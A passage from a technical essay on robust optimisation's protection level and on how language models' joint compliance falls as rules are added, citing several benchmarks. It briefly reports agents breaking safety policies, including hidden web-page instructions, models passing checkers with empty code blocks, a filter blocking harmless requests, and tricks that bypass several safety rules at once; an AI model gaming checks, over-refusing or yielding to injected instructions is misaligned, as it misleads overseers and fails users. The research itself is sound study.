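The saving is much smaller in PILOT4, where no constraint has more than 29 uncertain coefficients. Even for a constraint with 29, the sharper bound requires a Γ of between 13 and 14 for a 1% chance of violation, almost half the coefficients. Because the reserve covers the largest errors first, that half may account for most of the worst-case total. In Bertsimas and Sim's test, protection worsens the optimal value by about 7%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found a loss of at most 1% for NETLIB problems with errors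 of 0.1%, so Bertsimas and Sim presumably allowed for larger errors.

Ben-Tal and colleagues compare the three approaches on an investment problem with 199 risky assets and a bank account that pays 5%. Riskier assets have higher expected returns. The investor wants to maximize the profit that the portfolio has at least a 99.5% chance of reaching.

| Method | Profit reached with at least 99.5% probability |
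|---|---|
| Worst case for every asset | 5% |
| Protection level of 45.9 | 10.1% |
| Ellipsoid within the individual bounds | 12.0% |

Planning for the worst case puts all the money in the bank. The protection level, Γ, gives a lower profit than the ellipsoid but keeps the problem linear. Both methods are more cautious than necessary. In a million simulated years, with each return equally likely to take its highest or lowest value, the portfolio built with a protection level fell short less than 0.01% of the time, although 0.5% was permitted. Lowering Γ to 30.3 raised the profit to 13.95%, and the simulated risk of falling short was still only 0.42%. A planner who can simulate the errors may therefore give up much less profit than the formula suggests, but the result then depends on the simulation being realistic.

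Protecting a plan against uncertainty doesn't guarantee a better result even in bad conditions. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) tests plans for buying electricity at uncertain market prices on price scenarios that weren't used to make them. Raising Γ from 0 to 40 increased the average cost by about 14% overall and by about 9% in the worst 5% of scenarios. Costs varied less between scenarios, but a planner would need a strong preference for predictability to choose the higher Γ.

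### The marginal price

Bertsimas and Sim give a formula for the cost of a little more protection. If the protection level of constraint i rises by a small amount ΔΓᵢ, the best objective value changes by

−zᵢ × qᵢ × ΔΓᵢ.

Here zᵢ comes from the dual problem and is the extra room that one more unit of Γᵢ requires, and qᵢ is the constraint's shadow price. In the four-coefficient example with a Γ of 2.5, z is 3. If the shadow price is 2, raising Γ by 0.1 reserves another 0.3 units and lowers the objective by 0.6. The formula applies to small changes in linear problems whose optimal solution and shadow prices are unique. If the constraint is still slack after the reserve, slightly more protection does not lower the objective.

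When a threshold is tightened in equal steps, each step lowers the optimum at least as much as the one before, but each further unit of Γ can lower it less. The first units of Γ cover the largest errors and later ones cover smaller errors, so z falls if the solution stays the same. The shadow price may rise as the constraint leaves less room, so the overall effect depends on the problem. In the knapsack, the first 37 units of Γ lower the optimum by an average of 0.042 percentage points each, and the remaining 163 by an average of 0.024. The formula doesn't strictly apply there because the items can't be split, but the pattern is consistent with a falling z.

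### When errors are related

Errors often have a common cause. A drought, for example, can lower the yield of every field on a farm. Bertsimas and Sim handle this by writing each coefficient as its expected value plus a weighted sum of independent sources of error:

aⱼ + g₁ⱼη₁ + … + g_Kⱼη_K.

Each η is a source of error, such as rainfall, and gₖⱼ measures how strongly source k affects coefficient j. Γ now limits how many sources can take their worst values at once, and K, the number of sources, replaces n in the bound on the chance of violation. If five sources cause the errors in 200 coefficients, the planner needs full protection against all five to keep the chance of violation under 1%.

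Treating related errors as independent can leave a constraint with too little protection. Suppose a single source moves all 200 coefficients together, up or down with equal probability, and each error could use up one unit. A planner who assumed independence would choose a Γ of 33.9 and reserve 33.9 units, but half the time the errors would use up 200. If the planner had left no other slack, the constraint would fail 50% of the time instead of less than 1%.

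### Γ does not count constraints

Γ counts uncertain coefficients inside one constraint, not constraints. Every constraint stays in the problem, with its own Γᵢ and its own reserve, so the figure of 17% for 200 coefficients doesn't mean that a developer with 200 rules for a language model can enforce 34 and ignore the rest.

Adding constraints raises the protection each one needs if the overall chance of failure is to stay the same. If each of ten constraints fails with a probability of up to 1%, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10%. To keep the overall chance to 1%, the planner can limit each to 0.1%. For a constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients, this raises the required Γ from 33.9 to about 45. With 100 constraints, it rises to about 53. The protection level for each constraint therefore grows slowly, but the planner has to hold 100 reserves instead of one. The resulting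 loss in the objective depends on which constraints bind and how they overlap.

Errors in different constraints can also be linked, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that basic robust optimisation ignores these links. In their example, two uncertain coefficients in separate constraints each lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and always add up to 2. The problem has a solution whatever the true values are. The robust version has to allow for both coefficients being 0.5, which can't happen, and this leaves it with no solution and makes the price of robustness infinite.

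### Later criticism and refinements

A single Γ can be far too cautious when a solution uses only a few of the available options. Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, points out that the usual formula depends on the number of options available rather than the number chosen. In a network of 10,000 roads, for example, the simple bound gives a Γ of 303 for a 1% risk, which means full protection for any route of 30 roads. But errors on unused roads don't matter. If Γ depends on the number of roads in the route, it falls to about 17 for 30 roads, with the same guarantee. Poss reports that a variable Γ reduced the price of robustness by an average of 18% in knapsack problems. In tests on shortest paths and network design, it lowered the robust cost by anything from less than 1% to 40%.

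*Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) identifies problems in which raising Γ past a certain value no longer changes the solution. Reporting a Γ above that value would give a false impression of extra safety.

Caution has advantages when the model of the errors is wrong. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) describes portfolios built from ten assets using 300 months of past returns. On the original data, the portfolios built with a protection level tended to be more conservative than those from two other robust methods. When the researchers changed each return at random by up to 1% or 2%, the results for the portfolios with a protection level barely changed. Portfolios that had been exactly optimal for the original data were affected most, and their chance of a loss rose by as much as five or six percentage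 points.

Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, write that a principled way to choose Γ and the error bounds from data is "largely unknown" after more than 20 years of research. Their method starts from a list of observed cost scenarios and looks for error bounds and a Γ that approximate them. It then gives a guaranteed limit on how far the resulting solution can be from the best one for those scenarios. In one small illustration, the solution's worst cost is at most 1.56 times the lowest achievable. Calculating the guarantee exactly is computationally hard in general, but approximate methods quickly found uncertainty sets with guarantees close to the best possible. The guarantee covers only the scenarios on the list, so it doesn't protect against a new kind of error.

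*The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes another approach, robust satisficing, in which the planner first sets a target for the acceptable loss. The planner can then calculate the largest set of errors that the solution can withstand while still meeting that target. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) develops a version for decisions based on predictions. It looks for the decision whose shortfall from the target grows most slowly as reality departs from the prediction. A planner may find it easier to name an acceptable loss than a suitable Γ, but a target that is too ambitious will leave little or no protection.

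## How fast does compliance with all rules fall as rules are added?

A model may break a rule even when a single response could satisfy them all. One broken rule counts as failure, so each added rule is another chance to fail. If the model follows each of k rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability p^k.

| Chance that each rule holds | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | 50 rules |
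|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To follow all its rules 90% of the time, a model must follow each one 98.95% of the time if there are 10 rules and 99.79% of the time if there are 50. With five times as many rules, the model can break each one only about a fifth as often. A developer could set an acceptable total failure rate and divide it among the rules.

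Joint compliance, the share of responses that obey every rule, can be higher or lower if violations are not independent. Suppose a model has ten rules and obeys each 95% of the time. If violations are independent, joint compliance is about 60%. If no response breaks more than one rule, the ten 5% failure rates add up and joint compliance is 50%. If all violations occur in the same responses, 5% of responses break all ten rules and joint compliance is 95%.

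### A test with up to 12 rules

Vasileva gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules at once. In one task, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The benchmark has 36 types of rule, and a program rather than a language model checks each one. Another program discards combinations it can identify as impossible. Vasileva found no significant difference in average difficulty between the rules in short and long lists.

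Per-rule compliance, averaged over all the models, closely followed the formula

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Compliance with all rules fell from 70.7% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12. The average chance of obeying a given rule fell much more slowly, by about 8% of its previous value with each added rule. Vasileva fitted the formula for this slower decline to lists of up to eight rules, and it predicted the results for 9 to 12 rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

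These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows per-rule compliance for five of them, and the shortest list of rules for which each model's joint compliance was below 50%.

| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Joint compliance below 50% from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 rules |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 rules |
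| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 rules |

For 12 of the 15 models, compliance with all rules fell below 50% with three rules or fewer. Performance with one rule is a poor guide to performance with many. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Llama 3.1 405B when given one rule, but obeyed fewer of the individual rules when given eight.

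The drop in compliance with each rule can reduce joint compliance more than the increase in the number of rules does. If GPT-5.5 had kept its one-rule compliance rate of 98.4% for each of eight rules, it would have followed all eight 88% of the time, assuming independent failures. At its actual per-rule rate of 80.2%, the same assumption gives 17%.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that models fail different rules almost independently. The correlation between results on two rules averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that responses always pass both rules or fail both. The highest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule about the number of sentences and a rule that their first letters must spell a particular word.

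Overall, joint compliance was nevertheless far higher than it would be if failures were independent. With eight rules, per-rule compliance was 40.7%, so independent failures would give joint compliance of 0.08%. The actual figure was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Part of the gap comes from averaging across models with different compliance rates. Suppose one model obeys each rule 90% of the time and another only 10%. With eight independent rules, the first would obey all of them 43% of the time and the second almost never, for an average of 22%. Using their average per-rule rate of 50% instead would give only 0.4%. Calculating the rate separately for each of Vasileva's 15 models and then averaging raises the prediction from 0.08% to 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that.

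If rules are combined at random, differences in their difficulty don't raise compliance with the whole list above what multiplying the average rate predicts. Suppose a model always obeys half of the rule types and never obeys the other half. It then obeys both rules in a random pair about a quarter of the time, which is also the result of multiplying the average rate of 50% by itself. The benchmark's lists weren't fully random, however. With eight rules, the program discarded about 82% of combinations as impossible, so easy rules may have appeared together more often than they would by chance.

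Weak correlations also add up, because eight rules form 28 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated failures, would raise the predicted rate of compliance with all eight rules from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from responses that break many rules at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible tasks were refusals, which break most of the rules. Some models also left out the tags marking the final answer, so the program checked their reasoning along with the answer, and many rules failed together.

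GPT-5.5 also obeyed all its rules together more often than its compliance with each rule would suggest. With six rules, it obeyed each one 85.8% of the time. It obeyed all six at least 50% of the time, compared with the 40% expected if failures were independent.

In Vasileva's own comparison, joint compliance is higher than independence predicts for every list length up to 11, but the figures for short lists are unreliable. With one rule, joint and per-rule compliance are the same thing, so the excess should be zero, but it is 26 points. The prediction seems to use success rates averaged over lists of all lengths, which are too low for a list of one. It is therefore fair to describe most pairs of rules as nearly independent, but multiplying an average rate by itself can greatly underestimate how often a model follows a whole list.

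### Which rules fail first

As rules were added, compliance with rules about structure, such as an exact number of words or sentences, fell about twice as fast relative to its initial rate as compliance with rules about which words or letters to use. Compliance with the rule to use every word only once fell especially fast. Over the whole benchmark, models obeyed that rule 28% of the time but scored 79% when Vasileva gave partial credit for near misses, so they apparently understood it but couldn't keep to it throughout the response. With eight or more rules, models still obeyed the ban on a particular word 89% as often as when it was the only rule.

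A model can satisfy the checking program without doing what the rule's author wanted. When a rule called for code blocks, 82% of the responses that passed contained empty blocks. The program also rejected some correct answers. In a sample of near misses on a rule about ordering items, about 27% of the failures were correct answers in a format the program couldn't parse.

### Retries, corrections and room to answer

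Vasileva found that retrying helps much less than it would if attempts were independent. With independent attempts, a model that obeys the whole list 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time. Vasileva tested three models and counted a task as passed if any of five responses obeyed every rule. Joint compliance rose by at most 22 to 24 points, depending on the model, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by up to 51 to 54. The five responses were nearly always different, but they tended to fail on the same tasks.

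Asking a model to check and revise its response raised joint compliance by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Retries and self-correction typically let a model handle one or two more rules before joint compliance fell below 50%. Asking a model to write a plan first had no consistent effect.

Letting models write more sometimes improved compliance. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and some used part of this allowance to reason before answering. When Vasileva gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a larger allowance, its joint compliance fell below 50% at five rules instead of three. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. The main results use the larger allowance for Claude, so the comparison between models isn't entirely fair.

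Built-in reasoning has mixed effects on compliance. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off and all else unchanged. On a standard test with one or a few rules per task, reasoning lowered joint compliance by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for rules that require counting or organising the whole response, but fell by 8.5 points for rules about exact wording or punctuation. Much of that fall occurred because reasoning changed the length of the final answers. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the fall was only about two points.

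Repeating the rules can help when they are scattered through a conversation. Kutomanov describes an experiment with up to six formatting rules given at different points in a dialogue. Repeating all the rules at the end raised per-rule compliance by an average of 22.3 points. Models can therefore have trouble finding and remembering the rules, as well as obeying them.

### The same tasks with up to ten rules

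*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten compatible rules. The tasks were the same whatever the number of rules, so the results isolate the effect of adding rules better than a comparison of different tasks would. The last column of the table shows how often a model would follow all ten rules if they were equally hard and the model broke each one independently of the others.

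| Model | Compliance with 1 rule | Per-rule compliance with 10 rules | Joint compliance with 10 rules | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 6% |

The independence assumption works well here, since each row concerns one model and probably few responses failed as a whole. Where joint compliance is below the prediction, the reason may be that the model obeys some rules more often than others. If a model always obeys one rule and obeys another half of the time, it obeys both 50% of the time, but its average compliance of 75% predicts 56%.

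Multiplying the success rates for individual rules accurately predicts how often a model will follow all the rules only if each rate is measured with the other rules present. When Harada and colleagues multiplied rates measured for each rule alone, the prediction for ten rules was wrong by an average of 34 percentage points. With rates measured in lists of ten, the average error was 2 points. A developer who tests each rule separately can therefore badly misjudge how often the model will follow the full list, even if the rules don't conflict.

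The number of rules alone can also predict joint compliance, if the developer has results for lists of nearly the same length. A statistical model that used only the number of rules predicted joint compliance for ten rules with an average error of 3 points when it had data on up to nine rules, and 15 points when it had data on up to five.

Harada and colleagues also tested models on programming problems with up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed a limit on line length 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. It followed all six rules 1% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. A rule that a model usually follows on its own can therefore sharply reduce joint compliance, even though most pairs of rules in Vasileva's benchmark hardly affect each other.

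Measured compliance also depends on the checker. With ten rules on the writing tasks, GPT-4o's joint compliance was 21% when a program checked the responses and 66% when GPT-4o judged them itself. Studies that use a language model as the judge may therefore greatly overstate how well models follow long lists of rules.

### Hundreds of rules

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much longer lists with a benchmark called IFScale. A model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 particular words, and each word counts as a rule. The best of the 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500. Three patterns appeared:

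- Models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to about 150 rules and then declined.
- GPT-4.1 declined steadily.
- GPT-4o declined steeply at first and then levelled off at a low rate.

When the list had 150 to 200 required words, most models were more likely to leave out the ones near the end. When it had more than 300, the failures were spread more evenly, so putting the important rules first helped less.

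These figures measure the share of rules followed. A report that includes 68% of 500 required words leaves out 160 of them. Even a model that included each word 99% of the time would leave out five on average. If the omissions were independent, it would include all 500 in only 0.7% of reports.

Newer models do far better. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave out words at around 750 and left out nearly half by 2,000. Arize made only 92 requests to GPT-5.5, so these results are less precise than those of a larger study. Including 99% of 5,000 words still means leaving out 50 on average, so the results don't show that the model can obey 5,000 rules at once.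 To obey all 5,000 rules 90% of the time, a model would have to obey each one 99.998% of the time, assuming the rules are independent.

The same model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% joint compliance with seven of Vasileva's rules. The difference shows that compliance depends heavily on the kind of rule. A rule requiring a certain word stays satisfied once the word is in the report, but each sentence the model adds can break a rule about the total number of sentences. The number of rules a model can follow is therefore meaningful only for a particular kind of rule and standard of success.

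In Arize's test of Claude Opus 4.7, a safety filter often blocked requests with long lists of harmless rules, apparently because words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" appeared together. The team had to remove such words from the vocabulary and still had to retry many requests.

Changing the format of a list of rules seems to help less than shortening it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, their format, and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. According to Kutomanov, almost no response obeyed every rule once there were 80, whatever the format. No format was best for all five models.

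### Measuring a model's capacity in rules

In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, GPT-4o mini's limit was 37 or 38 rules, with 95% of the replacements correct. The test scores each replacement separately, so this limit isn't the number of rules the model can follow without any error. If a text calls for 100 replacements, a model that gets 95% of them right makes five mistakes.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) extended the test to seven mostly small models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The new capacities range from 10 to 36 rules. Kutomanov defines capacity by a success rate of 50% instead of 95%, because under the new statistical model the 95% figure depends on which load the experimenter uses to estimate how much requests vary in difficulty. GPT-4o mini is one of the seven, so its capacity is now at most 36 rules, even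 though the standard is much less demanding. The change in method clearly has a large effect, so the old and new figures aren't comparable.

The later study also separates three kinds of error, in which a model loses its place in the text, replaces a word incorrectly, or changes a word that no rule mentions. The original test did not detect the third kind. Among GPT-4o mini responses whose lines kept their original length, 66% of those with unwanted changes made every required replacement correctly. A model can therefore get a perfect compliance score even when it applies a rule where it shouldn't, much as an over-cautious model applies a safety rule to a harmless request.

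### Agents and company policies

The rules in real applications are more varied. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions for agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Kutomanov notes that even the best model in that study followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that use websites for office work under policies closer to safety rules, such as asking before deleting a customer's record, not inventing missing data, and ignoring hidden instructions on a web page. It has 375 tasks and 3,057 policies. Three agents completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so they broke a policy in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

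The agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one policy applied and 7.1% when five or more did. If they completed 24.3% of the tasks in both groups, the share of completed tasks without a violation fell from about 75% to 29%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of policies, because tasks with many policies may also have been longer or offered more opportunities to break one.

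These percentages are now mainly of historical interest because current agents can complete much harder tasks. Newer models have also replaced those that Harada and colleagues and Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested, and even Vasileva's results for Claude 4.7 Opus predate Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Arize's rerun suggests that the number of rules at which compliance starts to fall can change greatly within a year. The arithmetic still applies to newer models, but developers need new measurements to estimate p.

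### From format rules to safety rules

Most of this evidence concerns format rules, which apply to every response and are easy for a program to check. Many safety rules apply to only a few requests. Suppose a model has 50 safety rules, each rule applies to 2% of requests, and the model obeys an applicable rule 95% of the time. The model then breaks each rule on only 0.1% of all requests, and it obeys every applicable rule on about 95% of requests. If all 50 rules applied to every request, it would obey all of them on only 8% of requests.

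The higher figure assumes ordinary users. Someone trying to make the model misbehave will choose requests where a rule applies and focus on the rules that fail most often. Failures may also be less independent than in the format tests, because a trick that gets round one safety rule may get round others. Joint compliance counts every violation equally, even though one answer that helps with a weapon matters more than many small lapses in tone.

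Many safety rules are prohibitions, and the evidence on whether models keep following these is mixed. Models in Vasileva's benchmark could still avoid a forbidden word when they had many other rules to follow. But Kutomanov cites a study of an agent based on Mistral Large 3, whose compliance with prohibitions in its system prompt fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, although it continued to perform every required action. A ban on a type of behaviour is harder to check than a ban on one word, because the model has to recognise the behaviour whenever it comes up. The success of simple word bans and the steep decline in compliance with counting and structure rules are therefore both weak evidence about how well models follow safety rules.

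## How much task performance is lost when the rules are obeyed?

A model can obey every rule in its prompt and still get the task wrong because of those rules. Deleting the rules restores the lost performance, which distinguishes this loss from the alignment tax, the general ability a model loses when developers train it to behave safely.

Qi and colleagues measured task retention, which they call SustainScore, for 21 models on mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that require combining several facts. They drew five rules from each successful answer, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. They checked 200 of these rules by hand, and 195 matched the original answer. The table shows how much each model retained with all five rules in the prompt.

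| Model | Mathematics | Multi-fact questions | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9% | 78.9% | 61.2% | 77.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average. Models with 32 to 72 billion parameters kept between 65% and 82%.

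Some failures are reasoning errors. In one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. In other failures, the answer is nearly correct. One rule required Gemini 2.5 Flash to use the word "close" in the name of a function or variable. The model added it to the name of the main function, which the task had already specified, so it failed the task even though the code's logic was sound.

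### How much of the loss do the rules cause?

If a test counts only tasks that a model has already solved, it is likely to show some loss even without rules. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 tasks and solves each of the other 40 half the time. If it solves 80 on the first run, it will solve only about 70 of those again on a second run, a retention rate of 87.5%. It will also solve about ten tasks it failed before, so its overall success rate is unchanged.

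Qi and colleagues had the models choose the most likely next word every time, so repeating the same prompt should give nearly the same answer. But any change to the prompt can affect whether a model solves a borderline task. Of the mathematics problems they had previously solved, six models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% with a longer, rule-free wording and 86.5% to 91.3% with the five rules. The difference averaged about 5 points and ranged from 3 to 8 across the models. The researchers call the effect of the longer wording negligible, but it is about half of the total loss. They ran this control only in mathematics, so it's unclear how much of the larger losses in programming and multi-fact questions the rules caused.

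SustainScore counts a task as solved whether or not the response obeys the rules, so a model can score well by ignoring them. With rules added, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B still solved 95.8% of the mathematics problems it had solved without them, but it followed only 52.8% of instructions on a standard test. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the same model family, still solved 92.8% and followed 87.4%.

### Does attention to the rules cause the errors?

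Qi and colleagues suggest that models fail because they give the rules too much attention. Attention determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. At each step of a response, the researchers found the smallest set of words that together received half the attention. They then scored the step by dividing the rules' share of this set by the rules' share of all the text so far. A score of 2 means that rule words are twice as common in the set as they would be by chance. In seven models solving mathematics problems, failed responses had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end.

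This is only a correlation. Too much attention to the rules may cause wrong answers, but attention may also shift to the rules after the reasoning has gone wrong, or harder problems may cause both. Length alone could also raise the scores of failed responses, if they tend to be longer. The rules become a smaller share of the text as a response grows, so the score rises even if the share of rule words in the high-attention set stays constant.

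A causal test has to change the attention directly. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) did this in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* to make models follow instructions better. They added a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's words, which multiplies those words' weight relative to the rest by e^B. Across 15 tasks, this matched or beat the other methods they tried. In their theory, too large a B suppresses details the model needs for the task, which fits Qi and colleagues' proposed explanation. But in a small model that solves logic problems, a B of 2.5, which multiplies the relative weight by about 12, lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Attention can therefore change compliance, but nobody has shown that it caused the mathematics failures. A direct test would reduce attention to the rules in the failed cases and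 see whether the model then solved the problems.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. A developer can request the format in the prompt, and can also enforce it by blocking any next word that would break it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much each step lowered accuracy. It tested six models with publicly available weights on mathematics, science and logic questions, with answers in four formats. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points compared with free-form answers, and adding enforcement to the same prompt lowered it by another 1.6.

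When the prompt requested a format, about 24% of correct free-form answers became wrong (a retention score of 76%). Overall accuracy fell only about four points, from 61.5% to 57.3%, so many wrong answers must have become right. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled one answer per question, so many of these answers would probably have changed on a rerun even without the format request.

Formats may lower performance partly by changing how much working a model writes out. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time. Correct answers became wrong least often when the two versions were similar in length, and more than 40% of the time when their lengths differed most.

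*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with enforcing a format doing more harm than requesting it. In its tests of three models on school-level mathematics, requesting JSON had little effect or helped slightly. Enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues found that the request alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about nine points, but they used competition problems, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement. In one of their own tests, enforcement also caused a large loss. GPT-5.4 nano dropped 59 points in mathematics when they enforced XML, another structured format, because it filled in placeholder text instead of doing the calculation. The request alone lowered its score by less than three points.

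Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that requiring a format does little to reduce performance when a model has capacity to spare. On school-level problems, asking for JSON changed the accuracy of four models by at most four points. The table shows results for three of these models on hard competition problems. The detailed prose prompt asks for the same content as the JSON prompt but doesn't specify a format.

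| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss occurred because its answers reached the length limit before they were finished, but GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as long. Spare capacity is hard to measure in advance, since Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate with the simple prompt. Spare capacity is a circular explanation if the only sign of it is that a format does no harm.

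The loss also depends on how strict the JSON format is. Lee and colleagues found no loss when they asked the same Haiku model to answer competition mathematics problems in JSON. Their format required only the reasoning and the answer, while Fan's also had fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step.

### Reasoning before formatting

Letting a model reason before it formats its answer recovers most of the loss. When Lee and colleagues had the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass, accuracy rose by an average of 6.8 points compared with formatting in one pass. Letting the model think privately before it wrote the formatted answer raised accuracy by 9.2 points. In Fan's tests, reasoning first recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

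Both gains that Lee and colleagues report are larger than the original loss, so they can't consist only of recovered accuracy. The second pass lets the model reconsider the problem, and thinking improves free-form answers too. For example, Qwen3-32B's free-form accuracy in mathematics rose from 84.4% to 93.7% with thinking. When both used thinking, formatted answers were about as accurate as free-form answers on most of the reasoning tests.

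The second pass is safer than thinking, although it roughly doubles the text the model has to process. It significantly lowered accuracy in 2 of 72 comparisons, while thinking did so in 11. Thinking also did not remove the loss in writing quality when models had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Switching on reasoning also affected compliance in Senthil Kumar's tests of Qwen3. The average changed little, but 10% to 20% of prompts moved between full compliance and at least one violation. A developer who adds reasoning to protect accuracy therefore needs to test compliance again.

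### Rules combined with harder tasks

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) gave three models questions of varying difficulty together with a formatting rule. The table compares accuracy with and without a rule.

| Task | o4-mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
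| One school-level arithmetic problem | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |

The rule barely lowered scores when the model only had to recall a fact, and lowered them by 3 to 11 points when it had to reason. This fits Fan's account, but part of the loss may come from scoring errors. For example, the program that marked the exam questions sometimes took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, so it could misread responses when the rule required capitals throughout.

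The fall from 93% to 27% that Kutomanov cites also comes from this experiment, but it greatly overstates the effect of the rule. The 93% is o4-mini's accuracy on one problem without a rule, and the 27% is its accuracy on three problems in one prompt with a rule. On one problem, the rule lowered accuracy by about seven points. Mittal did not test three problems without a rule, but the number of problems alone can't explain the 27%, because o4-mini scored 54% on five problems with a rule.

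Harder tasks reduce compliance too. The models obeyed 86% to 89% of rules in the original writing tasks, but only 67% to 72% when the prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the response and much less for bans on commas or particular words. A prompt that highlighted the rule and repeated the reminder at the end raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. That prompt also left out the original writing task, so the reminder may not explain all of the improvement.

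*SciMIF* (2026), which tests models on scientific questions with images, found that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B were generally less accurate when the questions came with rules. The loss therefore also occurs in larger and newer models.

### Why task loss slows while joint compliance keeps falling

In another test, Qi and colleagues required eight models to include between 1 and 16 specific words in their answers to maths problems. On average, the models included more than 94% of the required words but solved only about 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the loss came with the first five words, and adding more barely changed the share of problems solved. The chance of including every required word would keep falling, however. If a model included each word 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would include all of 5 words 73% of the time and all of 16 words only 37%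 of the time.

One explanation is that some tasks are fragile, and nearly any added rule can make the model fail them. Suppose 16% of tasks are fragile, and each rule has a 50% chance of causing the model to fail a fragile task. After k rules, the model still solves

1 − 0.16 × (1 − 0.5^k)

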